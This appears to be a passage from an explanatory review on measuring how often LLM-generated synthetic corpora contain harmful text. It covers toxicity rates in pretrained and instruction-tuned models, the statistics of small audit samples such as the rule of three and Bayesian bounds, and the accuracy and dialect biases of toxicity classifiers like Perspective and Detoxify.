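| Training with toxicity labels, then asking for "non-toxic" | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
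| Raising the probability of non-toxic tokens | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Blocking offensive words did little to reduce toxicity, and putting a "non-toxic" label in front of the prompt did even less. Further training on about 150,000 documents selected for low toxicity was much more effective. The classifier method had the best results in the table, but it took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2. The researchers also generated only ten texts per prompt with it instead of 25, which probably makes its results look better than they should.

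Further training had succeeded, which suggested that the original training data was the problem, so the researchers scored that data for toxicity too. They found that 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, compared with 2.1 per cent in an open imitation of the corpus. OpenAI had blocked some offensive Reddit communities when it built the corpus, but the researchers still traced at least 40,000 documents to The_Donald, a forum Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 to WhiteRights, a forum Reddit had banned.

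Together these results suggest a plausible baseline of one to a few toxic texts in 100 when a pretrained model of that period wrote without constraints. If ATOMIC10x had a toxicity rate of 1.6 per cent, like GPT-2's unprompted text, it would contain about 100,000 toxic triples. Narrow prompts would have to cut the rate 160-fold to bring it down to one in 10,000.

### Rates in newer models

Most researchers now generate text with instruction-tuned models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared two small models before and after instruction tuning, using toxic and non-toxic prompts from an existing safety test.

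| Model | Non-toxic prompts, pretrained | Non-toxic prompts, instruction-tuned | Toxic prompts, pretrained | Toxic prompts, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 2.6% | 98.8% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 4.7% | 99.5% | 79.3% |

Instruction tuning reduced the figure for non-toxic prompts about eightfold in one model and nearly fivefold in the other. It helped much less with toxic prompts.

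It is unclear what the percentages measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but for another model, Bloom, the supposed average of 10.3 per cent (0.103) is higher than the expected maximum of 0.09. The percentages may instead be the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text, as in the 2020 study. The comparison between models is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves, and multiplying 2.6 per cent by the size of a corpus would not give a reliable estimate of how many toxic texts it contains.

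*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives a clearer rate. The researchers ran 1,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts 100 times each through Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller OLMo 2 1B, both without instruction tuning. A classifier marked 0.6 per cent of OLMo's outputs as toxic. This is well below the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those used a different classifier, so it is hard to say how much the models had improved.

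The toxic outputs were spread very unevenly across the prompts. Most prompts produced none in 100 runs, while an unfinished sentence about Hillary Clinton produced toxic text in 19 runs with each model. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, OLMo produced about 600 toxic outputs, so this prompt, one of 1,000, accounted for about 3 per cent of them. Another prompt, about supporters of Donald Trump, led to toxic text in 27 runs with Llama and three with OLMo. In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new prompts, each built around five words taken at random from the worst prompts. OLMo's rate with these prompts was 2.3 per cent, nearly four times as high, which suggests that subject matter alone has a considerable effect.

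*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic responses to 39.5 per cent of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. Three similar models did so for between 33.7 and 38.3 per cent. The researchers intended this as a stress test, and it is weak evidence about cooking guides or product reviews. But it shows that instruction tuning does not make a model safe on every topic, even when nobody tries to trick it with elaborate instructions.

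Figures from real use are scarce. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* cites an OpenAI estimate that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in live traffic show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers political slant, not offence, and comes from the company that makes the product. Still, it is based on what people ordinarily ask, and it is far lower than any rate measured with half-sentences from pages linked on Reddit.

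None of these studies measures how often the leading models of 2026 produce harmful text from ordinary prompts. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a harmful continuation of an apparently neutral prompt, but the example comes from Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, and does not show how often such continuations occur. Instruction tuning makes offensive text after innocuous prompts several times rarer, but these results are consistent with a rate of either one in 10,000 or one in 100 million for a current model writing school exercises.

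### Asking for a topic and asking for no offence

Researchers who generate a corpus can tell a model what to write about, what to avoid, or both. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models obey each kind of request. It uses four small models with up to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version.

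The researchers tested adding a topic by combining vague requests such as "Tell a story" with a sentence telling the model it was an expert on one of 60 subjects, from carrots to gymnastics. They tested removing toxicity by putting a request for decency, such as a request to write as Martin Luther King or Gandhi might, before prompts designed to provoke toxic text. They compared prompting with further training and with three forms of activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model as it writes. A larger language model rated the results, and its ratings agreed well with the researchers' own on both tasks.

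Prompting and further training were better than steering at adding a topic, and the text stayed fluent. Even when steering worked, it often produced repetitive nonsense, such as "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. But all three steering methods were better than prompting and further training at removing toxicity, often by a wide margin.

This partly supports West and colleagues, who relied on adding a topic. They observed that careful prompting kept GPT-3 on topic, which fits what Macocco and colleagues found. But the defence also requires on-topic text to be less toxic, and the study didn't measure whether texts about carrots were less toxic than texts with no set topic.

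The result is less encouraging for datasets whose makers told the model to avoid hate speech, violence and similar content, as with the literature-review tables generated by GPT-4o. But the experiment used deliberately provocative toxicity prompts, and a polite request may work better when nothing else in the prompt encourages harmful text.

### Instructions about character

Prompts for bulk generation often ask for a style or persona as well as a topic, so that the texts don't all sound alike. The prompts for the creative-writing part of the SYNTH corpus did this. Asking for a style or persona can raise the rate of harmful text even when the topic stays the same.

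Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, prompted three instruction-tuned models to show a high or low level of one of six personality traits. They then had the models continue 3,014 openings about professions, religions, political ideas and other subjects, as well as 1,199 of the hardest prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Agreeableness, which covers patience and willingness to forgive, had the largest effect on toxicity. The table gives average Perspective scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

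| Model | Ordinary prompts: no personality | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness | Hard prompts: no personality | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.1 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 21.2 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.5 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 26.1 | 10.6 | 36.7 |

On ordinary prompts, a disagreeable character raised Llama's average toxicity nearly fivefold, while an agreeable one lowered it only slightly because there was little to remove. On the hard prompts, an agreeable character cut average toxicity by half or more in all three models.

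These are average scores, not harm rates. An average of 3 could mean that every text scored 3, or that 3 per cent scored 100 and the rest zero. The average does limit how many texts could have scored high. GPT-4o-mini's average was 2.6, so at most 5.2 per cent of its texts could have scored 50 or higher. The true share is probably far smaller, since bland text usually scores slightly above zero.

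The personalities also affected stereotyping. Wang and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, so the right answer was always "unknown". On a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means always choosing the stereotype, low agreeableness raised Llama's average from 1.5 to 6.4 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.6 to 3.4.

Low honesty and humility raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's texts that were clearly positive from 34.5 to 92 per cent on ordinary prompts, but hardly changed its toxicity score. An auditor who looked only at toxicity would have missed the shift towards positive text.

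A corpus that uses thousands of personas has a separate harm rate for each one, even on a single topic. If 1 per cent of the personas are quarrelsome, a random sample of 100 texts will probably include only one or two generated with those personas.

### How much the constraint achieves

Narrow prompts make most drift off topic unlikely, which removes a source of harm that is present when a pretrained model writes about whatever comes up. How much harmful text remains depends on the topic. Tables about computer science papers may contain almost none. The conversations in SODA suggest that some will remain in text about everyday life, at least when it is longer than a few words.

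A direct test would use the same model and sampling settings to generate the same kind of text, at similar lengths, with and without the topic constraint. The same judge would then count the harmful texts in each set. There may be no published test of this kind.

Kim and colleagues came close to testing whether narrow prompts keep harmful text out. They had GPT-3.5 write 100 conversations with no story to start from, and asked people to compare these with conversations from SODA. The raters preferred SODA's, which they found more specific and more interesting. But they compared only quality, and the researchers report no safety results for the unguided conversations. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, 100 conversations would have included about one harmful one, too few for a useful comparison.

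A proper test might not show that narrow prompts reduce harmful text. Kim and colleagues describe conversations without context as dull, and a dull conversation is less likely to include a crime or a fight than one that begins with an event from daily life. An instruction-tuned model may write blander text by default than when a prompt asks for realistic human behaviour. If so, a prompt that restricts the model to everyday situations would raise the harm rate, even if the model always stayed on topic.

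## What reading 100 texts can show about millions

If 1 per cent of the triples in ATOMIC10x were harmful, the corpus would contain about 65,000 harmful triples. Someone who read 100 triples at random would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. When a sample contains no harmful triples, reversing the same calculation gives an upper bound, the highest harm rate that is still plausible given the sample.

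### The rule of three

Let p be the harm rate. A text picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, two independent picks are both harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and so on:

chance of no harmful text in n picks = (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 per cent and n at 100, this is 0.99^100, or 0.37. The chance shrinks as p grows, so a clean sample is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5 per cent:

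(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 3/n, a simplification called the rule of three that is accurate enough for most purposes. It follows from the exact formula because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 100 clean texts, the rule gives 3 per cent and the exact formula gives 2.95 per cent. The gap is wider in very small samples. For ten clean results, the rule gives 30 per cent, while the exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for early medical trials, gives 26 per cent.

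The rule comes from medicine, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to 1975. The standard reference is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). One of its examples concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make a scan clearer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to the same example. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reactions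 in a group of 167 patients.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

The bound is a ceiling on the harm rate and a poor estimate of it, because a corpus with no harmful text would also produce a clean sample. According to the drug-safety review, the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The 95 per cent confidence usually attached to the bound means that an auditor who uses the method on many corpora will set the bound below the true rate in at most one audit in 20. It doesn't give the probability that a particular corpus's harm rate is below its bound. Calculating that requires some prior view of the harm rate.

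### One harmful text in 100

West and colleagues found one triple with adult content in their sample of 100 from ATOMIC10x. If that triple counts as harmful, the observed rate is one in 100, but the true rate across the dataset may be higher or lower.

The usual error bar is a bad guide here. It takes the observed share and adds and subtracts a margin:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

If one text in 100 is harmful, this formula gives a range from −0.95 to 2.95 per cent, but a harm rate cannot be negative. If none is harmful, the margin of error is zero, which wrongly implies that the whole corpus is certain to contain nothing harmful. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations of language models. With samples of 100, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the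 time.

Those simulations used true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the formula does far worse when the event is rare. If one text in 1,000 were harmful, about 90 per cent of samples of 100 would contain no harmful texts. For each of those samples, the formula would give an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95 per cent interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 10 per cent of the time.

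*SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description, addresses the same problem. When a sample contains no match, it replaces the zero at the top of the interval with a bound like the rule of three, at 90 instead of 95 per cent confidence. It never sets that bound below 1 per cent, however large the sample.

Statisticians have a standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to samples that contain some harmful texts. It allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. The lower end is the rate at which a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing one or more harmful texts:

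1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025%

The upper end is the rate at which the sample would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing one or none:

(1 − p)^100 + 100 × p × (1 − p)^99 = 0.025, which gives p = 5.4%

The second term has a factor of 100 because the one harmful text could be any of the 100. At these rates, the 6,456,300 triples of ATOMIC10x would include between about 1,600 and 352,000 harmful ones.

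Bowyer and colleagues find that Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. They recommend using either the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

| Method | 95% interval for one harmful text in 100 |
|---|---|
| Usual error bar | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.025% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0.18% to 5.4% |
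| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0.24% to 5.4% |

The last three methods give lower limits that differ by a factor of almost ten, but their upper limits are similar, and the upper limit matters more to someone deciding whether to publish.

If the triple with adult content doesn't count as harmful, the upper bound is 2.95 per cent, or about 190,000 triples. This bound leaves a 5 per cent chance of error, all of it on the high side, since a rate can't be below zero. If the triple does count, the bound calculated the same way is 4.7 per cent, or about 300,000. The bound is high in both cases, but the classification of one triple changes it by more than 100,000.

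### How many texts would be enough

The next table shows how likely a sample of 100 triples is to contain no harmful text when such text occurs at different rates. It also shows how many triples an auditor would have to read for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and what that would cost at five seconds a triple and $15 an hour.

| True harm rate | Harmful triples in ATOMIC10x | Chance that 100 triples include none | Triples to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cost of reading |
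|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 323,000 | 0.6% | 59 | $1 |
| 1 in 100 | 65,000 | 37% | 299 | $6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 | 90% | 2,995 | $62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 650 | 99% | About 30,000 | $625 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 65 | 99.9% | About 300,000 | $6,250 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as much reading. At a rate of one in 100,000, the reading would cost slightly more than the roughly $6,000 spent generating ATOMIC10x. If each text were several hundred words long, the reading would cost that much even at a much higher rate.

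The 100 triples can't show that the prompts made a difference. Gehman and colleagues found that about 1.6 per cent of the texts GPT-2 wrote without a prompt were toxic. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would contain no toxic text 20 per cent of the time and at most one 52 per cent of the time, so a generator with no topic constraint could easily have produced the result that West and colleagues report. The comparison is rough, because a classifier judged GPT-2's texts while people read the triples. To show that careful prompts had cut the rate to a tenth of GPT-2's, the researchers would have needed about 1,900 triples, none of them harmful.

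Crowd workers rated 3,000 triples for quality and judged 10,000 for the correctness filter, so samples of that size were available. The paper doesn't report how often the workers ticked the form's box for offensive material. If they never ticked it, reporting that would have made the upper bounds much lower.

| Triples checked, none harmful | Upper bound on the harm rate | Upper bound on harmful triples in the corpus |
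|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 190,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 6,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,900 |

Workers would probably have ticked the box for a few triples in 10,000, and a sampling plan should allow for that. Each harmful text found raises the bound, from about 3/n for none to 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three. Even with three offensive triples in 10,000, the bound would have been about 0.08 per cent, far below the 3 per cent that 100 clean triples give.

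The size of the corpus hardly affects any of these bounds. A sample of 100 clean texts gives roughly the same maximum rate of harmful texts for the 1,957 literature-review tables that Wang, Ou and colleagues generated as for the 1.35 billion texts of FinePhrase. But the maximum number of harmful texts is under 60 for the tables and about 40 million for FinePhrase. A publisher who cares about the number of harmful texts, and not just their share, may therefore need a far larger sample for a large dataset than for a small one.

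### Which 100 texts

The formula multiplies the same probability n times, which is correct only if the reader picks every text independently and at random. Picks from a finished corpus are not quite independent, because the reader doesn't read the same text twice. *SignalCount* points out that this makes a clean sample slightly less likely than the formula implies, so the bound is conservative.

Reading texts that were generated together is a much bigger departure from random sampling. ATOMIC10x has about 39 triples for each of its 165,000 events, so if a file lists them by event, the first 100 lines cover only three events. The triples for a cruel event can all be unpleasant, while those for a dull one are likely to be all harmless. In the extreme case, where each event's triples are either all harmful or all harmless, 100 clean lines amount to a clean sample of three events, for which the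 upper bound is 63 per cent.

Most cases would be less extreme. Survey statisticians often use a rough formula for the number of independent texts that a clustered sample is worth:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of texts read from each cluster, and r measures how alike the texts in a cluster are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than any two texts, and 1 when each cluster is either all harmful or all harmless. If someone reads ten triples from each of ten events and r is 0.3, the 100 triples give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 10 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

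Engineers who test car sensors face a similar problem, since consecutive frames from one drive show almost the same scene. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanner, therefore applies the formula to independent units, which can be whole recorded sequences. Correcting for clusters afterwards is difficult in small samples. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals, which ignore clusters, contained the true value too rarely, and so did intervals with a standard correction for clusters. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly worked at every sample size they tried.

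Clusters also arise one step earlier, when the model writes the events. Each event prompt for ATOMIC10x contained ten of the 100 seed events, so a given seed appeared in about a tenth of the prompts. If someone read the output of only five prompts, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five contained a particular seed, such as the one in which X unloads an atomic bomb.

A random draw from the whole corpus is quick and avoids both problems. If 100 triples are drawn this way from ATOMIC10x, the chance that at least two belong to the same event is only about 3 per cent. West and colleagues state that the 10,000 triples for their filter were a random sample. The interval of 0.025 to 5.4 per cent holds only if they also picked the 100 triples for the ethics section at random.

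Even a random sample gives weak evidence about individual parts of a corpus. About 14 of 100 random triples would describe how others see X, the relation in which insults seem most likely. If all 14 were clean, the upper bound for that relation would be 19 per cent, or about 170,000 triples. An auditor who suspects one part of a corpus can sample more texts from it and weight the results to compensate.

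### What the readers count and what they miss

A harm rate also depends on the definition of harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that the scoring rule determines which event an evaluation counts, and therefore the rate. For the same texts, a rule that flags borderline cases gives a higher rate than one that flags only extreme ones.

Auditors have a reason to start with a broad definition of harm. If 3,000 random triples contain nothing that even a sensitive reader would object to, the bound of 0.1 per cent also holds for every narrower kind of harm the definition includes. A narrow definition gives no bound on harms outside it. "Significantly harmful", the standard in the ATOMIC10x check, is both narrow and vague. Auditors should settle the definition before they read anything, because otherwise they can see an awkward example and then decide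 that it doesn't count.

The formula further assumes that readers notice every harmful text in front of them. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who meets a report of zero events to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. For texts, this is easy to put into numbers. If a reader catches a share s of the harmful texts, a random text is both harmful and noticed with probability s × p. A clean report then has this chance:

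chance that the reader reports nothing = (1 − s × p)^n

The upper bound on p is therefore the ordinary bound divided by s. If a reader who catches 80 per cent of harmful texts finds none in 100 triples, the bound is 2.95 / 0.8, or 3.7 per cent. This raises the upper bound on the number of harmful triples in ATOMIC10x from about 190,000 to 238,000. If the reader catches half, the bound is 5.9 per cent, or 381,000 triples.

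So careless reading is a smaller problem than a small sample. If crowd workers had been able to spot only half of harmful triples and had reported none among the 10,000, the bound would be 0.06 per cent, about 50 times lower than the bound from 100 triples read perfectly. Readers miss more as they tire, so reading extra texts helps somewhat less than the formula suggests, but rarely 50 times less.

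Dividing by s works only if s is above zero for every kind of harm. A reader who doesn't know that a phrase is an insult in some community will miss it every time, and reading more triples won't help. A second reader with the same background may not help much either. Two readers who each catch 80 per cent would together catch 96 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they are likely to overlook the same subtle cases.

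Few researchers who report a spot check say how reliable their readers were. West and colleagues measured how well three workers agreed on whether triples were correct. The workers scored 40.8, which the researchers describe as moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Workers might agree more or less about whether a text is offensive. An auditor can estimate s directly by hiding some known harmful texts in the sample and counting how many the readers find, though the estimate will be too high if the planted texts are cruder than the real ones.

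### What a small clean sample does show

A random sample of 100 texts can rule out a corpus full of harmful text. If 5 per cent of the texts were harmful, only about one such sample in 170 would contain none. A broken prompt, a badly chosen source or a model that repeatedly produces abuse would usually show up in the sample, and it makes sense to look for those problems first.

Kaur defends small tests against critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur prefers to use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. A sample of 100 texts with none harmful is about 150 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1 per cent as it is if the rate is 5 per cent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same sample is only 1.05 times as likely at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, so it is almost no help in choosing between those two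 rates.

The rule of three also ignores everything people knew before they read the sample. West and colleagues had a reason to expect little harm, namely that their prompts asked for simple everyday situations. A Bayesian calculation can take this into account. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each harm rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the sample. For a rate, the convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Winkler and colleagues explain that a prior with these parameters carries as much information as having already seen a harmful cases among a + b. The update is simple addition:

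after finding k harmful texts in n: a becomes a + k, and b becomes b + n − k

The average of the distribution is a / (a + b). Suppose someone thinks about one triple in 1,000 is harmful, and holds this view as firmly as if they had read 1,000 triples and found one harmful. Then a is 1 and b is 999, and they are 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.30 per cent. After 100 clean triples, b is 1,099 and this upper limit falls to 0.27 per cent, about a tenth of the 2.95 per cent given by the rule of three.

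The table repeats the calculation for people with different expectations. In each row a is 1, and b is whatever gives the expected rate.

| Expected harm rate beforehand | 95% limit beforehand | After none in 100 | After one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (all rates equally likely) | 95% | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.27% | 0.43% |
| 0.01% | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.047% |

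The prior affects the upper limit on the rate, and for people who start out confident it determines nearly all of it. Someone who expects a rate of 0.01 per cent has almost the same limit after reading 100 clean triples as before, because they already expected a clean sample. They may well be right about the corpus, but the 100 triples provide little evidence that they are.

Finding a harmful triple raises the estimate. Someone who expected a rate of 0.1 per cent and then found one harmful triple in 100 should nearly double their estimate of the number in the corpus, from about 6,500 to 11,700. If adult content counts as harm, the sample that West and colleagues present as reassuring should have made a confident reader slightly less confident.

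Winkler and colleagues show that a prior meant to favour no particular rate doesn't work when a sample contains no cases, because the priors that statisticians usually regard as neutral give different answers. For 100 clean texts, treating all rates as equally likely gives a limit of 2.9 per cent, while another common choice, with a and b both at 0.5, gives 1.9 per cent. Even smaller values of a and b can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should state a realistic prior openly. For the contrast agent, they base the prior on the known risk of the old one, and after 167 patients without a reaction they get a limit of 0.11 per cent instead of 1.8.

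Radiologists had long experience with the old agent, so their prior had a solid basis. Nobody had a comparable record for everyday triples written by GPT-3 in 2021. A filter discarded about 1 per cent of SODA conversations as violent, hateful or sexual, which would support a prior closer to 1 per cent than to 0.01 per cent, though conversations are much longer than triples. After 100 clean triples, someone who expected 1 per cent and someone who expected 0.1 per cent would still have very different limits, 1.5 and 0.27 per cent. After 3,000 clean triples, their limits would nearly agree, at 0.10 and 0.07 per cent.

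## Whether a classifier or a language model can replace the human reader

Classifiers can check text much faster than people can read it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, used a classifier to rate the safety of web pages containing about 1.15 trillion tokens, which took about 579 GPU hours. At roughly that speed, one GPU could score all of FinePhrase within weeks or months, while people would need many centuries to skim it. Because a classifier can check every text, it avoids the problem of small samples, provided its labels are right.

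### How a screen sorts texts

ToxicityGate, the toxicity screen in CuratorKIT, scores texts with Detoxify, an open classifier. It accepts low-scoring texts, rejects high-scoring ones and can send those in between to a language model judge such as GPT-4o-mini.

Stricter thresholds remove more harmful texts but also more harmless ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social science texts, which often discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic.

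The judge can correct the classifier only on texts that score in the doubtful range. If Detoxify gives a harmful text a score of 0.03, the gate accepts it without sending it to the judge. This is most likely when the harmful text isn't rude. For example, a toxicity classifier has nothing to detect in a cheerful cooking guide that gives dangerous advice about storing rice.

### How accurate classifiers are

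Gehman and colleagues used Google's Perspective classifier in their 2020 study and checked it by hand on 100 web texts and 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Their judgements matched Perspective's on 88 per cent of the web texts, with a correlation of 0.83, and on 80 per cent of the generated texts, with a correlation of 0.65. With samples this small, the drop in agreement could be chance, but the drop in correlation probably isn't. A likely reason, given by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), is that Perspective was trained on comments from online discussions and wasn't built for text from language models.

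Agreement figures combine two kinds of error that matter differently to an auditor. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts a screen flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) tested three screens on a public collection of 522 toxic and 1,158 non-toxic texts. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures.

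| Screen | Toxic texts flagged | Non-toxic texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 55% | 5% | 82% |
| Llama Guard, an open safety classifier | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with the researchers' own prompt | 91% | 16% | 72% |

Perspective missed nearly half of the toxic texts. It did slightly worse on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled, where it caught 51 per cent of the toxic ones. Some of these misses are unsurprising, because the researchers also counted misinformation and instructions for crime as toxic, which Perspective was not designed to detect. GPT-4o caught 79 per cent. Its false alarms were often pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent event without endorsing it, and a corpus about everyday life contains many similar cases.

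### Errors that affect some groups more

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled and picks up accidental patterns in them. Gay people are a common target of abuse, so the word "gay" appears often in toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. In early tests by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

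Dialect also affects how classifiers rate text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes work by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels in the training data were part of the cause, since raters who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Newer tools still have this problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested a classifier from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English.

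Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed the effects of these errors when developers use classifiers to make a model less toxic. They filtered the training data of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, filtered its outputs, and steered it away from toxic text during generation. Without these methods, 44 per cent of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic text in 25 tries. Filtering the outputs cut this to 5 per cent, and the best combinations of methods to 1 per cent, as measured by Perspective.

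The researchers then asked people to rate 300 texts from each version. The raters agreed that the models had become less toxic. But after the strongest treatments, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 per cent contained the word "gay".

The strictest filter had also removed 78 per cent of the training documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its predictions worsened most on text about marginalised groups and text in African American English. By Perspective's scores, 72 per cent of prompts in this dialect led the untreated model to produce at least one toxic text, compared with 59 per cent of prompts in white-aligned English, but human raters found almost no difference in toxicity between the two.

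Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One steering method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, made it almost 400 times as high.

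Screening a finished corpus doesn't damage the generator in this way, but it deletes the same kinds of harmless text, so a model trained on the rest sees fewer examples of them.

### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and users will get no direct help moving to another. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter training data in 29.

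Hartmann and colleagues complain mainly that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a record of changes, so the same text could get a different score a year later. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the prompts from the 2020 study. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Rescoring also changed a well-known ranking of 37 language models by toxicity, in which one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The outputs of GPT-2 and GPT-3 from the 2020 study also scored lower on the newer version, so the toxicity rates that Gehman and colleagues reported depend partly on the version they used.

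Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. The average FinePhrase text has roughly 1,400 characters, so if an auditor submitted one whole, Perspective would have scored only about a third of it. Mendu and colleagues avoided this by cutting pages into 500-character pieces and taking the highest score for each page.

Researchers often used Perspective both to remove toxic text from training data and to evaluate the models trained on the rest. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides the tool's mistakes, because a model that has learned to avoid whatever Perspective wrongly flags will score well on it. The same problem would arise if someone cleaned a generated corpus with a classifier and then cited that classifier's scores as proof that the corpus was clean.

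Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. But anyone can keep a copy of a particular version and rerun it, which is why Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear versions. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompts. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still compare new tools with Perspective.

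### Language models as judges

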